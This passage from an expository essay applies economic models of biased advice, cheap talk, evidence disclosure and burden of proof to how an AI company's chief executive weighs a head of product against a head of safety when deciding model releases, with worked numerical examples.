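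The equilibria that survive divide the states into intervals, as with a single adviser, and only one adviser changes his answer at each break. In one of them, the chief executive chooses 1/9, 1/2 or 8/9. Only the head of product changes his answer at 2/9, and only the head of safety does at 7/9. If the head of product reads the state 0.01 too high and the head of safety reads it correctly, the decision changes in about one hearing in a hundred. Under the self-serving test, with the head of product speaking second, the same mistake would change the decision at every state below 5/6.

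Her expected loss in this equilibrium is 0.016. That is about forty times the loss the self-serving test would give with perfect advisers, but still well below the 0.028 she would expect with one adviser. Consulting advisers with opposing biases therefore still helps, but less than it would if they were perfect. For evenly spread states and squared losses, Lu finds that another adviser who leans the same way and is no less biased adds nothing. On a long scale, the best pair is the least biased adviser on each side, and consulting more people typically helps only a little. Both advisers need to be moderate here, whereas the size of the first speaker's bias made no difference in the self-serving test.

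### Small responses to small gaps

If the decision has two parts, taking the lower of the two advisers' figures for each part, which Meyer and colleagues call the min rule, can do better. Suppose the head of product wants wider access than the chief executive does, and a compliance officer wants stricter monitoring but has no stake in access. Both know the test results. The head of product recommends access of 0.31 and monitoring of 0.50, and the compliance officer recommends 0.30 and 0.52. The rule gives access of 0.30 and monitoring of 0.50.

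Under the min rule, if one adviser is honest, the other's lies can only lower a figure, which neither of them wants. An honest mistake moves the decision by no more than the size of the mistake. Battaglini's method of asking each adviser a different question also has this advantage, but it requires her to know the exact direction of each bias. The min rule works for biases of any size, and it would still work if the head of product turned out to want slightly stricter monitoring as well.

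Meyer and colleagues give the general condition for learning everything from advisers whose biases may be arbitrarily large and may point anywhere within a known range of directions. The condition has a simple version for decisions with two parts. If the decision maker could learn everything from advisers known to have the two least aligned biases in that range, she can do so whatever the actual biases are. When each part has its own scale from 0 to 1, the condition depends on whether the advisers could want to move either scale in opposite directions.

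Suppose the compliance officer might also want slightly narrower access. Both advisers report that a model needs no monitoring, but the head of product puts the right access at 0.50 and the compliance officer at 0.40. The chief executive must choose access of at most 0.40 to deter the head of product from exaggerating, but at least 0.50 to deter the compliance officer from understating. She can't punish the compliance officer by lowering monitoring, because it is already zero, so she again faces the problem of opposed advisers on a single scale.

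So this repair won't rescue a hearing between a head of product and a head of safety who disagree about everything.

### Asking advisers to declare their bias

The chief executive could also ask each adviser how biased he is before he sees the test results. If she hears only one adviser, he has a good reason to understate his bias. Suppose that adviser is the head of product, with a bias of 1/6. If he admits it, he can credibly divide the scale only at 1/6, and his expected loss is 0.076. If he convinces her that his bias is 1/12, she responds to "high" with a decision of 0.667 instead of 0.583, and his expected loss falls to 0.052.

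A decision-maker could try to reward an adviser for admitting a large bias by agreeing to a more detailed conversation afterwards. The preliminary draft *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) shows that this fails when there is one adviser whose bias may be high or low. Any reward large enough to make a highly biased adviser admit his bias would also lead a less biased one to claim a high bias. The only exception is an equilibrium in which she ignores whatever the adviser says next.

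Truthful declarations of bias become possible when two advisers compete for the job. In a model by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, both advisers declare their biases, and the decision maker hires one, who alone learns the state and advises her. An adviser who isn't hired does no better than he would if she ignored all advice, so both want to be hired. Neither knows what the other will declare. With suitable hiring odds and consequences for the loser, each type of adviser prefers to declare his bias truthfully. In one example, the decision maker does better with declarations than she could in any equilibrium without them.

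This might help the decision-maker choose whom to appoint, if the candidates want the post and haven't yet seen the results. It doesn't make a two-sided hearing honest, because she ends up with one adviser and nobody checks what he says about the state.

Knowing the bias does not always help either. In the example with one adviser, the chief executive's expected loss is 0.038 if she wrongly believes the bias is 1/12, and 0.049 if she knows it is 1/6. The mistake helps her because the adviser then divides the scale at 1/4 instead of 1/6, which is a more even split. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a more general finding by Li and Madarász (2008), who compared a single adviser who must disclose his bias with one who cannot. They found that a decision maker who is averse enough to large errors may prefer not to know the bias. With two advisers and the self-serving test, by contrast, the same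 mistake raised the chief executive's loss about sevenfold.

### What the gap between two reports can mean

Suppose the head of safety and the head of product have each given a figure for how widely to release a model, without hearing the other's. Before interpreting the difference, the chief executive should check that both have seen the same facts. If one has studied demand and the other dangers, their figures can be far apart even when both are honest, and she needs to combine what they know instead of deciding whom to believe. She can ask each to state what he observed separately from what he recommends.

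**A small gap** is often an honest difference in reading, and which figure is higher helps her judge whether it is. If the head of safety says 0.52 and the head of product says 0.50, neither has exaggerated in the direction she would expect, so a mistake is the most likely explanation and any decision between the two figures is reasonable. If the head of product's figure is higher, either adviser may have exaggerated slightly. She could find out how large honest gaps usually are by having both assess old models when nothing depends on the answer. Within that range the midpoint is sensible, since equally biased advisers who exaggerate by similar amounts will cancel each other out. If the gap is near the top of the range whenever a real release is at stake, they are probably exaggerating as much as she tolerates.

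A large gap is harder to explain by small errors. If each adviser simply asked for what he wanted, biases of 1/12 and −1/12 would put their figures 1/6 apart. A wider gap suggests that at least one of them is exaggerating beyond what he wants, has badly misread the results, has seen something the other hasn't, or is more biased than the decision-maker thought. She can't tell which from the figures alone. If she takes an extreme decision to punish them, she is betting that the gap came from deliberate lying.

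If the advisers speak in turn and the decision maker applies the self-serving test, she should be wary of a second proposal that only just passes, such as 0.667 after a first report of 0.50. The first speaker may have made a small mistake or told a small lie, or she may have underestimated a bias. If the first speaker was truthful, or was off by less than 1/12 through a mistake or a lie, the first figure is closer to the truth than the second. But if she always kept the first figure in such cases, the first speaker would have no reason to be exact.

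The test produces **complete agreement** when both advisers are honest and accurate, but agreement can also hide an error. If the head of product speaks second and agrees, the head of safety's figure is probably not too low, but there is little evidence about whether it is too high. If the head of safety overlooked a danger that the head of product noticed, the head of product has no reason to mention it. The two may also have relied on the same faulty evaluation, the head of safety may have raised his figure to forestall a worse proposal, or one of them may have given in to pressure.

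Two written figures that match exactly are stronger evidence, as long as the advisers worked independently, but independent advisers shouldn't match every time. If each honest reading is equally likely to be off by −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 or 0.02, two independent readings will match in only one hearing out of five. Advisers who match in nearly every hearing have probably compared figures beforehand or copied them from the same source.

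## Putting a yes-or-no question to two opposed advisers

If the chief executive can only release a model or hold it, she has no third option that would make both advisers regret lying. Much of the benefit of consulting advisers with opposing biases is then lost, and hearing both may be no better than hearing one.

The state is now the net benefit of releasing the model, equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The chief executive wants to release the model if the state is above 0, the head of product if it is above −0.3, and the head of safety only if it is above 0.2. Both advisers know the state. The chief executive's loss is now the benefit she gives up by choosing wrongly, so she loses 0.1 if she holds a model worth 0.1 or releases one worth −0.1. Without advice, her expected loss is 0.25.

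The head of product wants to release models between −0.3 and 0.2, and the head of safety wants to hold them. A quarter of all models fall into this disagreement zone. Outside it, both advisers want what she wants, so the second adviser can help her only by telling her something about the models inside it.

### Why talk reveals nothing inside the zone

The zone includes a good model worth 0.1 and a bad one worth −0.1. What the advisers say about each model determines its chance of release. The head of product always tries to raise this chance, and the head of safety always tries to lower it.

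In a hearing on the bad model, the head of product could argue as he would for the good one, while the head of safety argues as he normally would against the bad one. The chance of release must then be at least as high as in a normal hearing on the good model. Otherwise the head of safety would already be using his arguments against the bad model to stop the good one.

In a normal hearing on the bad model, the chance of release must again be at least as high, because the head of product could always use the arguments he would make for the good model if they worked better. So the bad model is at least as likely to be released as the good one. Swapping the two models in this argument shows that the good one is also at least as likely to be released as the bad one, so their chances are equal. The same is true of any two models in the zone.

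*Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022) proves this for any finite number of states. It holds even if both advisers report privately to a trusted mediator, who then recommends a decision, so changing the speaking order or allowing replies can't help either.

On the release scale, when the advisers contradicted each other, the chief executive could make a decision that both disliked. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, points out that she cannot do this when she has only two options. Whichever she chooses in the zone where the advisers disagree, one of them gets exactly what he wants. Each behaves there like an extremist, even if he would agree with her about a very good or very bad model.

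### What to do when they disagree

She can still choose what happens when they disagree. If she holds, she loses the good models between 0 and 0.2, for an expected loss of 0.2²/4 = 0.01. If she releases, she lets through the bad models between −0.3 and 0, for an expected loss of 0.3²/4 = 0.0225. Tossing a coin would give an expected loss of about 0.016. Holding is best, and she does not need to commit to it in advance, because the models they disagree about are worth −0.05 on average.

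But if she holds whenever they disagree, she releases a model only when the head of safety recommends it, which she could have done without consulting the head of product. If she released whenever they disagreed, only the head of product's advice would matter.

The table also shows what happens if the head of safety is stricter and wants to release only above 0.6.

| Whom she hears | Expected loss, safety's threshold at 0.2 | Expected loss, safety's threshold at 0.6 |
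|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Head of product | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Head of safety | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Both, holding on disagreement | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Both, releasing on disagreement | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

With the stricter head of safety, the average model the advisers disagree on is worth 0.15, so she does better to release in those cases. Holding loses four times as much value as releasing (0.09 against 0.0225). Holding is better only if she weights harm from a bad release more than four times as heavily as an equally large missed benefit.

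A stricter head of safety can thus make the company less safe. With his threshold at 0.2 and equal weights, she releases no bad models. Once his threshold passes 0.3, she does better by siding with the head of product, which means releasing all the bad models above −0.3, or 15 percent of all models. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* finds more generally that a more biased second adviser never helps and may do harm when each adviser recommends what he wants. On the release scale, by contrast, even a head of safety who wanted to withhold every model could make the head of product's advice more useful.

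Two advisers who both lean towards release can in theory do better. Arieli and colleagues' result allows the chance of release to vary among states in which both advisers want the same thing. She can again have them report simultaneously and follow the more cautious report, but both advisers would gain if they both lied about a mildly bad model.

### Changing the question or the advisers

The chief executive may be able to add a middle option, such as access for selected customers, but this doesn't help if it is half a release, with half the benefit of a good model and half the harm of a bad one. Throughout the zone, the head of product would still want as much release as possible and the head of safety as little as possible. Choosing limited access whenever they disagreed would leave the chief executive 0.016 worse off, the same as tossing a coin.

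Suppose instead that limited access is worth half as much as a full release to each of the three, plus 0.15 because it keeps out the most dangerous uses, and that each adviser values a full release at the state minus his threshold, which is again 0.2 for the head of safety. The head of product now prefers limited access to full release when the state is below 0, and the head of safety prefers it to holding when the state is above −0.1. Between −0.1 and 0, both want limited access most. They now agree in part of the zone where they used to want opposite things, so their advice can depend on the state. With a full scale of options, the methods for moderate advisers can be used again.

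The result also assumes that both advisers know the same thing. Suppose again that the head of product knows only a model's usefulness and the head of safety knows only its danger. Usefulness and danger are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A release is now worth the usefulness minus the danger, and the two advisers' thresholds are −0.1 and 0.1.

The chief executive's expected loss is 0.047 if she hears either adviser alone. If she hears both and releases only when both recommend it, her expected loss falls to 0.032. The head of product recommends release when usefulness is above 0.13, and the head of safety does when danger is below 0.47. Each has to reason as if the other had recommended release, because otherwise his own answer would change nothing. But with thresholds of −0.3 and 0.2, the head of product would recommend releasing every model under this rule, so only the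 head of safety's answer would matter.

The result also fails when an adviser's bias is uncertain, though this doesn't necessarily help the decision-maker. Suppose the head of safety's threshold is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, and the head of product's is −0.3. If the decision-maker holds on disagreement, she releases a model worth 0.2 half the time and never releases one worth 0.05, so the chance of release varies with the state. But the head of safety still decides every case, and the decision-maker's expected loss is 0.0125 whether or not she also hears the head of product.

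### When lying has a cost

Verifiable evidence would remove the problem, but so far the advisers have been able to lie without penalty. In Vaccari's model, two opposed advisers who know the state each report a number at the same time, and the decision maker then chooses between two options. Telling the truth carries no penalty, but the penalty for a lie grows with its distance from the truth. The penalty may be the effort of building a false case, or the credibility and influence the adviser expects to lose.

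Babbling is then impossible, because an adviser whom the decision maker ignored would tell the truth to avoid the cost of lying, and that would give her reason to listen to him.

In this example, the thresholds are −0.3 and 0.3, and the penalty for a lie is five times the square of its size. When the advisers are equally placed, as they are here, Vaccari finds that the decision maker sides with whoever reports the more extreme number. If the head of product says 0.12 and the head of safety says −0.15, she holds, because −0.15 is further from zero.

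Suppose the state is −0.2 and the head of safety reports it truthfully. The head of product would have to report at least 0.2 to win a release. That lie would lower his payoff by 0.8 and the release would raise it by only 0.1, so he tells the truth too. In this example, both advisers always tell the truth when the state is below −0.1 or above 0.1. Under cheap talk, the decision-maker could not distinguish among states between −0.3 and 0.3.

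Closer to zero, each adviser sometimes lies, and the other can't predict when. At a state of 0.05, the head of safety tells the truth about 78 percent of the time and the head of product only 20 percent. The head of product exaggerates more often even though the facts favor his side, because the head of safety could beat a truthful report of 0.05 with any report below −0.05. The decision maker wrongly holds back about 15 percent of such models.

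When the penalty for a lie rises more than proportionally with its size, as it does here, Vaccari's model also predicts that large lies will be more common than small ones. If both numbers are on the same side of zero, the one closer to zero is the truth. For example, if the head of product says 0.15 and the head of safety says 0.05, the state is 0.05, because the head of safety would have reported a number below zero if he had lied.

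Her expected loss in this example is about 0.0005, compared with 0.0225 under cheap talk. Most of that improvement comes from the cost of lying. With the same cost and only the head of product advising her, she would lose 0.0025 in the least informative equilibrium that *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* considers. Adding the head of safety reduces that loss by about four fifths.

A sufficiently sceptical decision maker could do even better with one adviser. Suppose she released only when the head of product reported at least 0.245. Exaggerating that much would be worth it to him when the model was good but not when it was bad, so she would never choose wrongly. But he would hardly report 0.24 for a bad model either. If she accepted 0.24, he would stop exaggerating as far as 0.245, and her threshold would begin to fall. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* rules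 out such equilibria by requiring her to treat nearly identical reports alike, and its case for a second adviser depends on this requirement.

Vaccari also finds equilibria in which two advisers reveal everything she needs, but he rejects them as implausible. In his main example, she would have to hold a model after both advisers truthfully reported the same positive number.

The second adviser can mislead the decision maker as well as correct the first, but *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* shows that adding him helps if he would lose enough by lying. Vaccari also shows that the decision maker may do better to investigate for herself than to hear two opposed parties, if her findings are precise enough and she obtains them often enough.

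A chief executive could discourage lying by recording each adviser's estimate and comparing it with what happens after the release. This would probably restrain the head of product more than the head of safety. If she releases a model because of an inflated estimate, the results may show that the estimate was wrong, but if she holds one back because of an exaggerated warning, she may never find out how valuable the model would have been.

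## Asking for evidence and rewarding those who find it

So far the chief executive has had no way to check what her advisers tell her. Suppose she now acts only on findings that an adviser can withhold but cannot fake, such as a test log. He can still mislead her by showing only part of what he has. If the right point on the release scale is 0.30, the head of product could show results proving that it lies between 0.20 and 0.60, or that it is at least 0.25, but no genuine results could prove that it is above 0.40.

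### Why one adviser can be enough

A sceptical chief executive needs only one adviser of this kind. She knows that the head of product favours release, so she assumes he has shown her all his evidence for a wider release and chooses the lowest point that evidence allows. Suppose the state is 0.30. If he proves only that it is at least 0.25, she chooses 0.25, so he does better to prove that it is at least 0.30. The same reasoning applies at every state, so she always learns the right point.

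Economists call this unravelling. Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, shows that for it to happen, the decision maker needs to know only the direction of the adviser's bias, however large that bias is. Even an extremist, who reveals nothing in cheap talk, then reveals everything.

Unravelling, in which suspicion of withheld evidence leads an adviser to disclose everything, fails if the decision-maker doesn't know which way he leans. Suppose he proves that the state lies between 0.40 and 0.60, and she chooses 0.50. He may have seen 0.45 and wanted a slightly wider release, or seen 0.55 and wanted a slightly narrower one, and in either case he gets exactly what he wanted. Mezzetti finds that full disclosure is then never an equilibrium, and that advisers gain by hiding which way they lean. It might be hard to tell, for example, which way a safety researcher who owns company shares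 leans.

### What opposed advisers add

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant evidence, as is commonly believed. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may not need competition. For other decision makers, competition is generally not enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

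Suppose the chief executive is credulous and always picks the middle of the range that the evidence leaves open. The state is 0.30, and the head of product, whose bias is 1/12, wants 0.383. If he is the only adviser, he proves that the state lies between 0.20 and 0.567, so she chooses 0.383.

The head of safety wants 0.217 and has the same test results. He prefers 0.30 to 0.383, so he gains by proving the exact state. If he instead showed a selection of them that brought the decision down to 0.25, the head of product would gain by proving the exact state. The head of safety wants to correct any decision that is too high, and the head of product any that is too low, so only 0.30 is left uncorrected. She reaches it without considering why either of them showed what he did.

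This also removes the difficulty with yes-or-no decisions. If a model is worth −0.1 and the chief executive is about to release it, the head of safety can prove that she shouldn't. Two advisers with extreme biases are therefore as useful as two with moderate biases.

To be sceptical, the decision-maker must also know what an adviser could have shown her. She can't be suspicious about a missing test if she has never heard of it. Milgrom and Roberts find that when advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, she may need less of this knowledge, or none, because the adviser whom the test favours will bring it up.

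The argument holds only if, for every wrong decision, someone would gain from correcting it. Two advisers who lean the same way may not meet this condition. At a state of 0.30, the chief engineer and the head of sales, with biases of 1/40 and 1/9, both prefer any decision between 0.30 and 0.35 to the right one, so neither would correct a credulous chief executive who chose 0.33. The person who would gain must also have the evidence, so a head of safety who never saw the results could not correct her. That person must also be able to show her the evidence without losing anything by doing so, and to make her understand it.

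### Reading silence

An adviser who shows no evidence may not have any. Suppose the head of product wants as wide a release as possible. With probability 3/4, he has a test result that proves the exact state, and otherwise he has no evidence. He can show a result if he has one, but he cannot prove that he has none.

If the adviser is silent, the chief executive chooses 1/3, so he shows her every result above 1/3 and hides the rest. Half of his silences occur because he has no result, and the average state is then 1/2. The other half occur because he is hiding a result below 1/3, and the average state is then 1/6. The average over all his silences is 1/3, so she is right to choose 1/3.

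The table shows how her response changes with the probability that he has a result.

| Chance that he has a result | Her decision when he is silent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.057 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.037 |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The more certain a decision maker is that an adviser has a result, the more his silence suggests to her that the result hurts his case, and the less he can hide. She can therefore learn more from him by finding out which tests he ran, even if she never sees the results he withholds.

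### The burden of proof

A decision-maker with two opposed advisers also has to decide what to do if both are silent. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates for himself. He finds that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator who investigates is as well informed, on average, as the parties are. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof well, that is, choosing which side loses when neither proves its case.

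Suppose that a model is equally likely to be fit or unfit for release. If it is fit, the head of product can prove it 80 percent of the time. If it is unfit, the head of safety can prove it 40 percent of the time. When neither has proof, both stay silent. This happens with a fit model in 10 percent of all cases and with an unfit one in 30 percent, so when both are silent, the model is unfit three times out of four.

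The chief executive should hold the model, which places the burden of proof on the head of product. He is the better-informed adviser, so she can infer more from his silence. She then decides wrongly in 10 percent of all cases, compared with 30 percent if she released the model instead.

Now suppose she sends her own investigators, who find proof 60 percent of the time whether the model is fit or not. When they find nothing, the odds are still even, so she is wrong half the time, or in 20 percent of all cases. Her investigators know as much on average as the two advisers, but their finding nothing does not favour either answer. In this simple case, the advantage of hearing the advisers disappears if both advisers are equally well informed.

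Shin's 1996 working paper of the same title traces the advantage to increasing returns. In this example, raising the head of product's chance of finding proof from zero to 40 percent would not help the chief executive, because she could still infer no more from his silence than from the head of safety's. Raising it from 40 to 80 percent would cut her error rate from 30 percent to 10 percent. She would not get increasing returns from improving her own investigators' chance of finding proof.

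The better-informed side does not always have to carry the burden of proof, because one kind of error may be worse than the other. Suppose the head of safety could prove danger 90 percent of the time and the head of product could prove fitness 40 percent of the time. If both were silent about a model, it would be fit six times out of seven. The decision-maker should release it unless releasing a bad model does more than six times as much harm as holding back a good one.

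Legal rules often assign the burden of proof separately for each claim. The arbitration rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, cited in O'Malley's *Rules of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2012), require each party to prove the facts it relies on. A company could adopt the same rule, but it would still need a default decision for cases in which neither side proves enough.

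### Why two partisans may search harder than one investigator

So far, whether an adviser had evidence was a matter of chance. In practice, someone has to look for it, and the chief executive may not be able to observe how much effort they make. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that this is a reason to hire two partisans instead of one impartial investigator.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model in a form that suits a small example. In the example, selected customers already have access to an AI model. The chief executive can withdraw it, leave access as it is, or open it to everyone. An investigator can search for a serious danger, which would be a reason to withdraw it, and for a large benefit, which would be a reason to open it. Each search costs him $6,000 worth of effort and succeeds with probability 0.4, independently of the other.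 Access stays as it is if both searches fail, or if both succeed, because the findings then cancel out.

The chief executive can see the evidence, but she cannot write a contract that depends on its quality or on how hard anyone looked. She can only tie a bonus to her decision. Suppose she asks one investigator to do both searches and offers him $25,000 if the decision changes.

| What the investigator does | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Cost of effort | Expected gain |
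|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One search | 0.40 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Both searches | 0.48 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |

He will do only one search. The second adds just 8 percentage points to his chance of the bonus, because it may turn up evidence that cancels what he found in the first, leaving him no better off than if he had found nothing.

She would have to raise the bonus to $75,000 to make both searches worthwhile for him, and he would then earn $36,000 on average for effort worth $12,000. This works only if he commits to both searches in advance, because if he can see the outcome of the first before starting the second, he will stop as soon as the first succeeds. If each search succeeded at least half the time, a second search would not improve his chance of the bonus, so no bonus of this kind would persuade him to do both.

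Now suppose she hires two people. One searches for danger and gets $25,000 if she withdraws the model, while the other searches for benefits and gets the same if she opens it. Each earns his bonus if his own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. His expected bonus is therefore $6,000, just enough to pay for his effort. She gets both searches for $12,000, a third of what the single investigator would cost.

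People who already care about the outcome may need even less reward. *Partisan Advocates*, a follow-up to Dewatripont and Tirole's article, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side. The heads of product and safety probably do not need a bonus to look for evidence that helps them. *Partisan Advocates* also considers contracts that reward the information itself. If a company can verify that someone ran a test properly, it can pay him for running it, whatever the result, which solves the problem with the single investigator. Tests with a fixed procedure suit this kind of contract better than open-ended searches for ways to misuse a model.

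When both advisers search at the same time, the head of product may give up if the head of safety finds a danger early, since the best he can still achieve is to leave access unchanged, which pays him nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that searching in turn avoids this problem, because the second searcher's bonus can depend on what the first one found. In the example, the head of product would get $15,000 for keeping access unchanged if the head of safety had found a danger, and $15,000 for opening the model if the head of safety hadn't. Either way, his expected bonus just covers his effort. But searching in turn delays the decision, or means less searching if time is short.

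Beniers and colleagues compare this to budgeting in many European governments, where spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. They also point out that a decision maker who has only two options and leans towards the status quo saves effort by asking for reasons to change first. A chief executive who would hold back a model by default could ask for evidence of its benefits before paying anyone to look for dangers. But in a real company, this might delay the search for dangers until just before the launch.

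### What advocates hide

In the example, each searcher can find only evidence that helps his own side, so he has nothing to hide. Real advocates also find evidence that hurts their side. If a customer trial reveals a danger, the head of product has a reason to keep quiet, and the chief executive will learn of it only if the head of safety finds it too. The single investigator is also tempted to hide evidence, because if he finds some on both sides, he could collect his bonus by reporting only one side's.

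Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker but holds a different opinion about the state of the world. The more his opinion differs from hers, the harder he searches for evidence, but the less he reveals of what he finds. He searches partly to persuade her and partly because she will suspect him of hiding something if he shows her nothing.

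### When a second adviser weakens the search

That fear of prejudice is weaker when someone else also provides evidence. In a 2017 article on biased experts who can conceal their findings, Navin Kartik, Frances Xu Lee and Wing Suen showed that one expert's presence can make another search less.

To see why, suppose again that a model is equally likely to be fit or unfit. The chief executive sets the breadth of its release equal to the probability that it is fit. The head of product wants a wide release. If he searches, he finds proof of whether the model is fit half the time, and he shows her the proof only if the model is fit. If she expects him to search and he shows her nothing, she puts the probability that the model is fit at 1/3.

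Searching gives him an average release of 1/2, whereas not searching leaves him with 1/3. The search is therefore worth 0.167 to him.

Now she also expects the head of safety to search, with the same chance of finding proof, and to show only proof that the model is unfit. If both are silent, their silences offset each other and she chooses 1/2. If the head of product doesn't search, he gets 1/2 when the model is fit. When it is unfit, he gets 0 if the head of safety proves it and 1/2 otherwise. He averages 0.375, so searching is worth only 0.125 to him.

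If the burden of a search is equivalent to 0.15 for him, he will search when he is the only adviser and she expects him to, but not when the head of safety also searches. She cannot count on both advisers to search, because the same is true of the head of safety. Kartik, Lee and Suen found that a decision maker may prefer one biased expert to two, even when their biases are opposed.

This result is compatible with Dewatripont and Tirole's. They compare two partisans with one impartial investigator, and their partisans search for different things and receive bonuses that cover their effort. Kartik, Lee and Suen compare two partisans with one partisan, and their partisans investigate the same question at their own expense. A company that wants both advisers to search should therefore give them different questions where it can and pay for the tests.

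### When showing evidence has a cost

Showing evidence can also be a burden for an adviser who already has it. He may have to write it up, take it through legal review, or reveal a trade secret. Hiding it can be a burden too, if he feels guilty or if someone may find out. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) ask how each kind of burden changes the effect of a second adviser. In their model, each adviser may have separate evidence on the same question or none, and cares only about moving the decision maker's belief up or down.

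If advisers face no expense or penalty for showing or hiding evidence, each shows exactly what he would have shown alone. The decision maker then benefits from the second adviser's evidence without losing any of the first's.

If showing evidence lowers an adviser's payoff, each adviser shows less when the other shows more. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which two opposed advisers are worse than one. A model is again equally likely to be fit or unfit, and the chief executive sets the release equal to the probability that the model is fit. Each adviser has a result 80 percent of the time. Three results in ten are conclusive, and the rest point the right way 70 percent of the time. Showing a result lowers an adviser's payoff by 0.36, measured on the same scale as the release.

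When the head of product is the only adviser, he shows weak good news as well as conclusive good news. The weak good news leads the decision-maker to put the probability at 0.70. If he hid it, she would put it at 0.31. He gains 0.39 by showing it, which is more than he loses by doing so.

When the head of safety can show conclusive bad news, the head of product gains less by showing his weak result. He believes the model is probably fit, so he expects the head of safety to have no such proof. The head of safety's silence will then raise the chief executive's estimate even if the head of product shows nothing. Hiding his result would now leave her estimate at about 0.34 on average. The gain from showing it falls to just under 0.36, so he keeps it to himself. The head of safety also hides weak bad news for the same reason.

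| What the advisers show | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.250 |
| One adviser, who shows weak and conclusive results in his favour | 0.186 |
| Two opposed advisers, who show only conclusive results | 0.190 |
| Two opposed advisers, if both still showed what they would alone | 0.145 |

Adding the second adviser does little harm, but she loses the much larger benefit he could have brought. Lowering the cost of showing evidence does not always help. If the cost were 0.38 instead of 0.36, there would be an equilibrium in which one adviser shows nothing and the other shows what he would show alone, for a loss of 0.186. The silent adviser could be the head of safety, who would then hide even conclusive proof of danger. A chief executive who fears a bad release more than a missed opportunity would be unlikely to consider this an improvement.

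Costs of hiding evidence have the opposite effect. An adviser who is only just willing to hide a result knows that the truth is worse for him than the chief executive thinks. He expects the other adviser's evidence to bring her closer to the truth, which makes hiding less worthwhile. Each adviser therefore shows more evidence when the other does, and the chief executive always gains from a second adviser. As an example of such a cost, Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that the American road safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

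Their main results assume that the advisers have separate evidence. If both rely on the same test result, and each may or may not have seen it, opposed advisers are each less likely to disclose it than they would be alone, even when disclosing it takes no money or effort. When both are silent, the chief executive cannot tell whether the head of product is hiding bad news or the head of safety is hiding good news, so silence hurts each adviser's case less.

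She may still be better off with both advisers. The head of product in the earlier example has a result three quarters of the time and, when he is the only adviser, shows her every result above 1/3. If an equally well-informed head of safety joins him, he shows only results above 1/2, but the head of safety shows those below 1/2, and her expected loss falls from 0.037 to 0.021. If the head of safety saw the results less often than the head of product, she would no longer see some of the results between 1/3 and 1/2 that the head of product used to show.

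### Which claims in a release decision can be checked

Before a release, the chief executive can ask each adviser to separate what he can prove from what he believes. The table lists some claims that product and safety staff might make.

| Claim | Evidence she can ask for | What an adviser could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| "The model passed the danger tests." | Logs of every run, with the settings used | Failed runs, or settings under which the model does worse |
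| "Testers got it to help with an attack." | Full red-team transcripts, the records of staff who try to make the model misbehave | The number of attempts that failed |
| "Trial customers rarely misuse it." | User data from the whole trial | Customers who left, or misuse that nobody looked for |
| "Demand will be enormous." | Signed orders and usage so far | Cancelled orders |
| "The risk is not worth taking." | None, since this is a judgement | – |

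She cannot check the part of a demand forecast that goes beyond what the orders prove, or the judgement in the last row. For both, she still needs the methods for handling such advice.

A genuine log can mislead her if she does not know how many other runs there were. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 40 percent of runs. If the head of product runs the test five times, he has a 99 percent chance of getting at least one clean run to show her. The head of safety can select a failure in the same way. If an attack works in 2 percent of attempts, a tester who tries it a hundred times has an 87 percent chance of at least one success, and the transcript of that success will look the same as one from a model that fails every time.

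She can prevent this by having staff register each test before they run it, as drug companies do with clinical trials, and by having the system store every log where both advisers can read it. She then knows which results exist and can tell if an adviser withholds one. Both advisers should present their evidence in the same meeting, so that each can point out what the other has omitted. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), which allows staff to misreport at a cost, also supports an adversarial and public procedure, which it finds is the only efficient one that resists collusion and avoids needless complexity.

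The money for tests should come from a central budget. If the head of product has to pay for danger tests out of his launch budget, he will probably want fewer of them, because he is paying for evidence that may stop his launch. The company should also pay for the time it takes to write up results and get them through legal review, whether its own staff or outside assessors did the testing. Making evidence cheaper to show does not always help when there are two advisers, so the company should combine this with a penalty for withholding a result, large enough that hiding it costs more than showing it.

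### When nobody ran the test

The chief executive will sometimes have no result from a test that could have settled the matter. Her inference should depend on who could have run it. If the head of product could have run it easily and had good reason to expect credit for a clean result, she should suspect that he feared a bad result or had already seen one. He should bear the burden of proof, and she should hold back the model or limit its release until he runs the test.

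If the head of safety had the staff, access and time to look for a particular danger and reports nothing, the decision-maker can treat his silence as some evidence that the danger is absent, but not if he received the model two days before the meeting. If nobody knows how to test for the danger, she can't infer anything from either adviser's silence and has to go by how likely the danger seemed beforehand and how bad it would be.

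She should announce these defaults before testing begins. An adviser who knows that a missing test will count against him has a reason to run it, but if he first learns of the rule at the meeting, it is too late to run the test and he can only argue about the rule.

### Signs of selective evidence

A chief executive can easily notice that two teams have unequal budgets and still misread their results. In the burden-of-proof example, the product team found proof twice as often as the safety team, and releasing whenever safety had proved nothing tripled the chief executive's errors. Underfunding the safety team weakens its case against release, so the absence of a strong case is uninformative. Before comparing the teams' findings, she should compare what each team was able to test.

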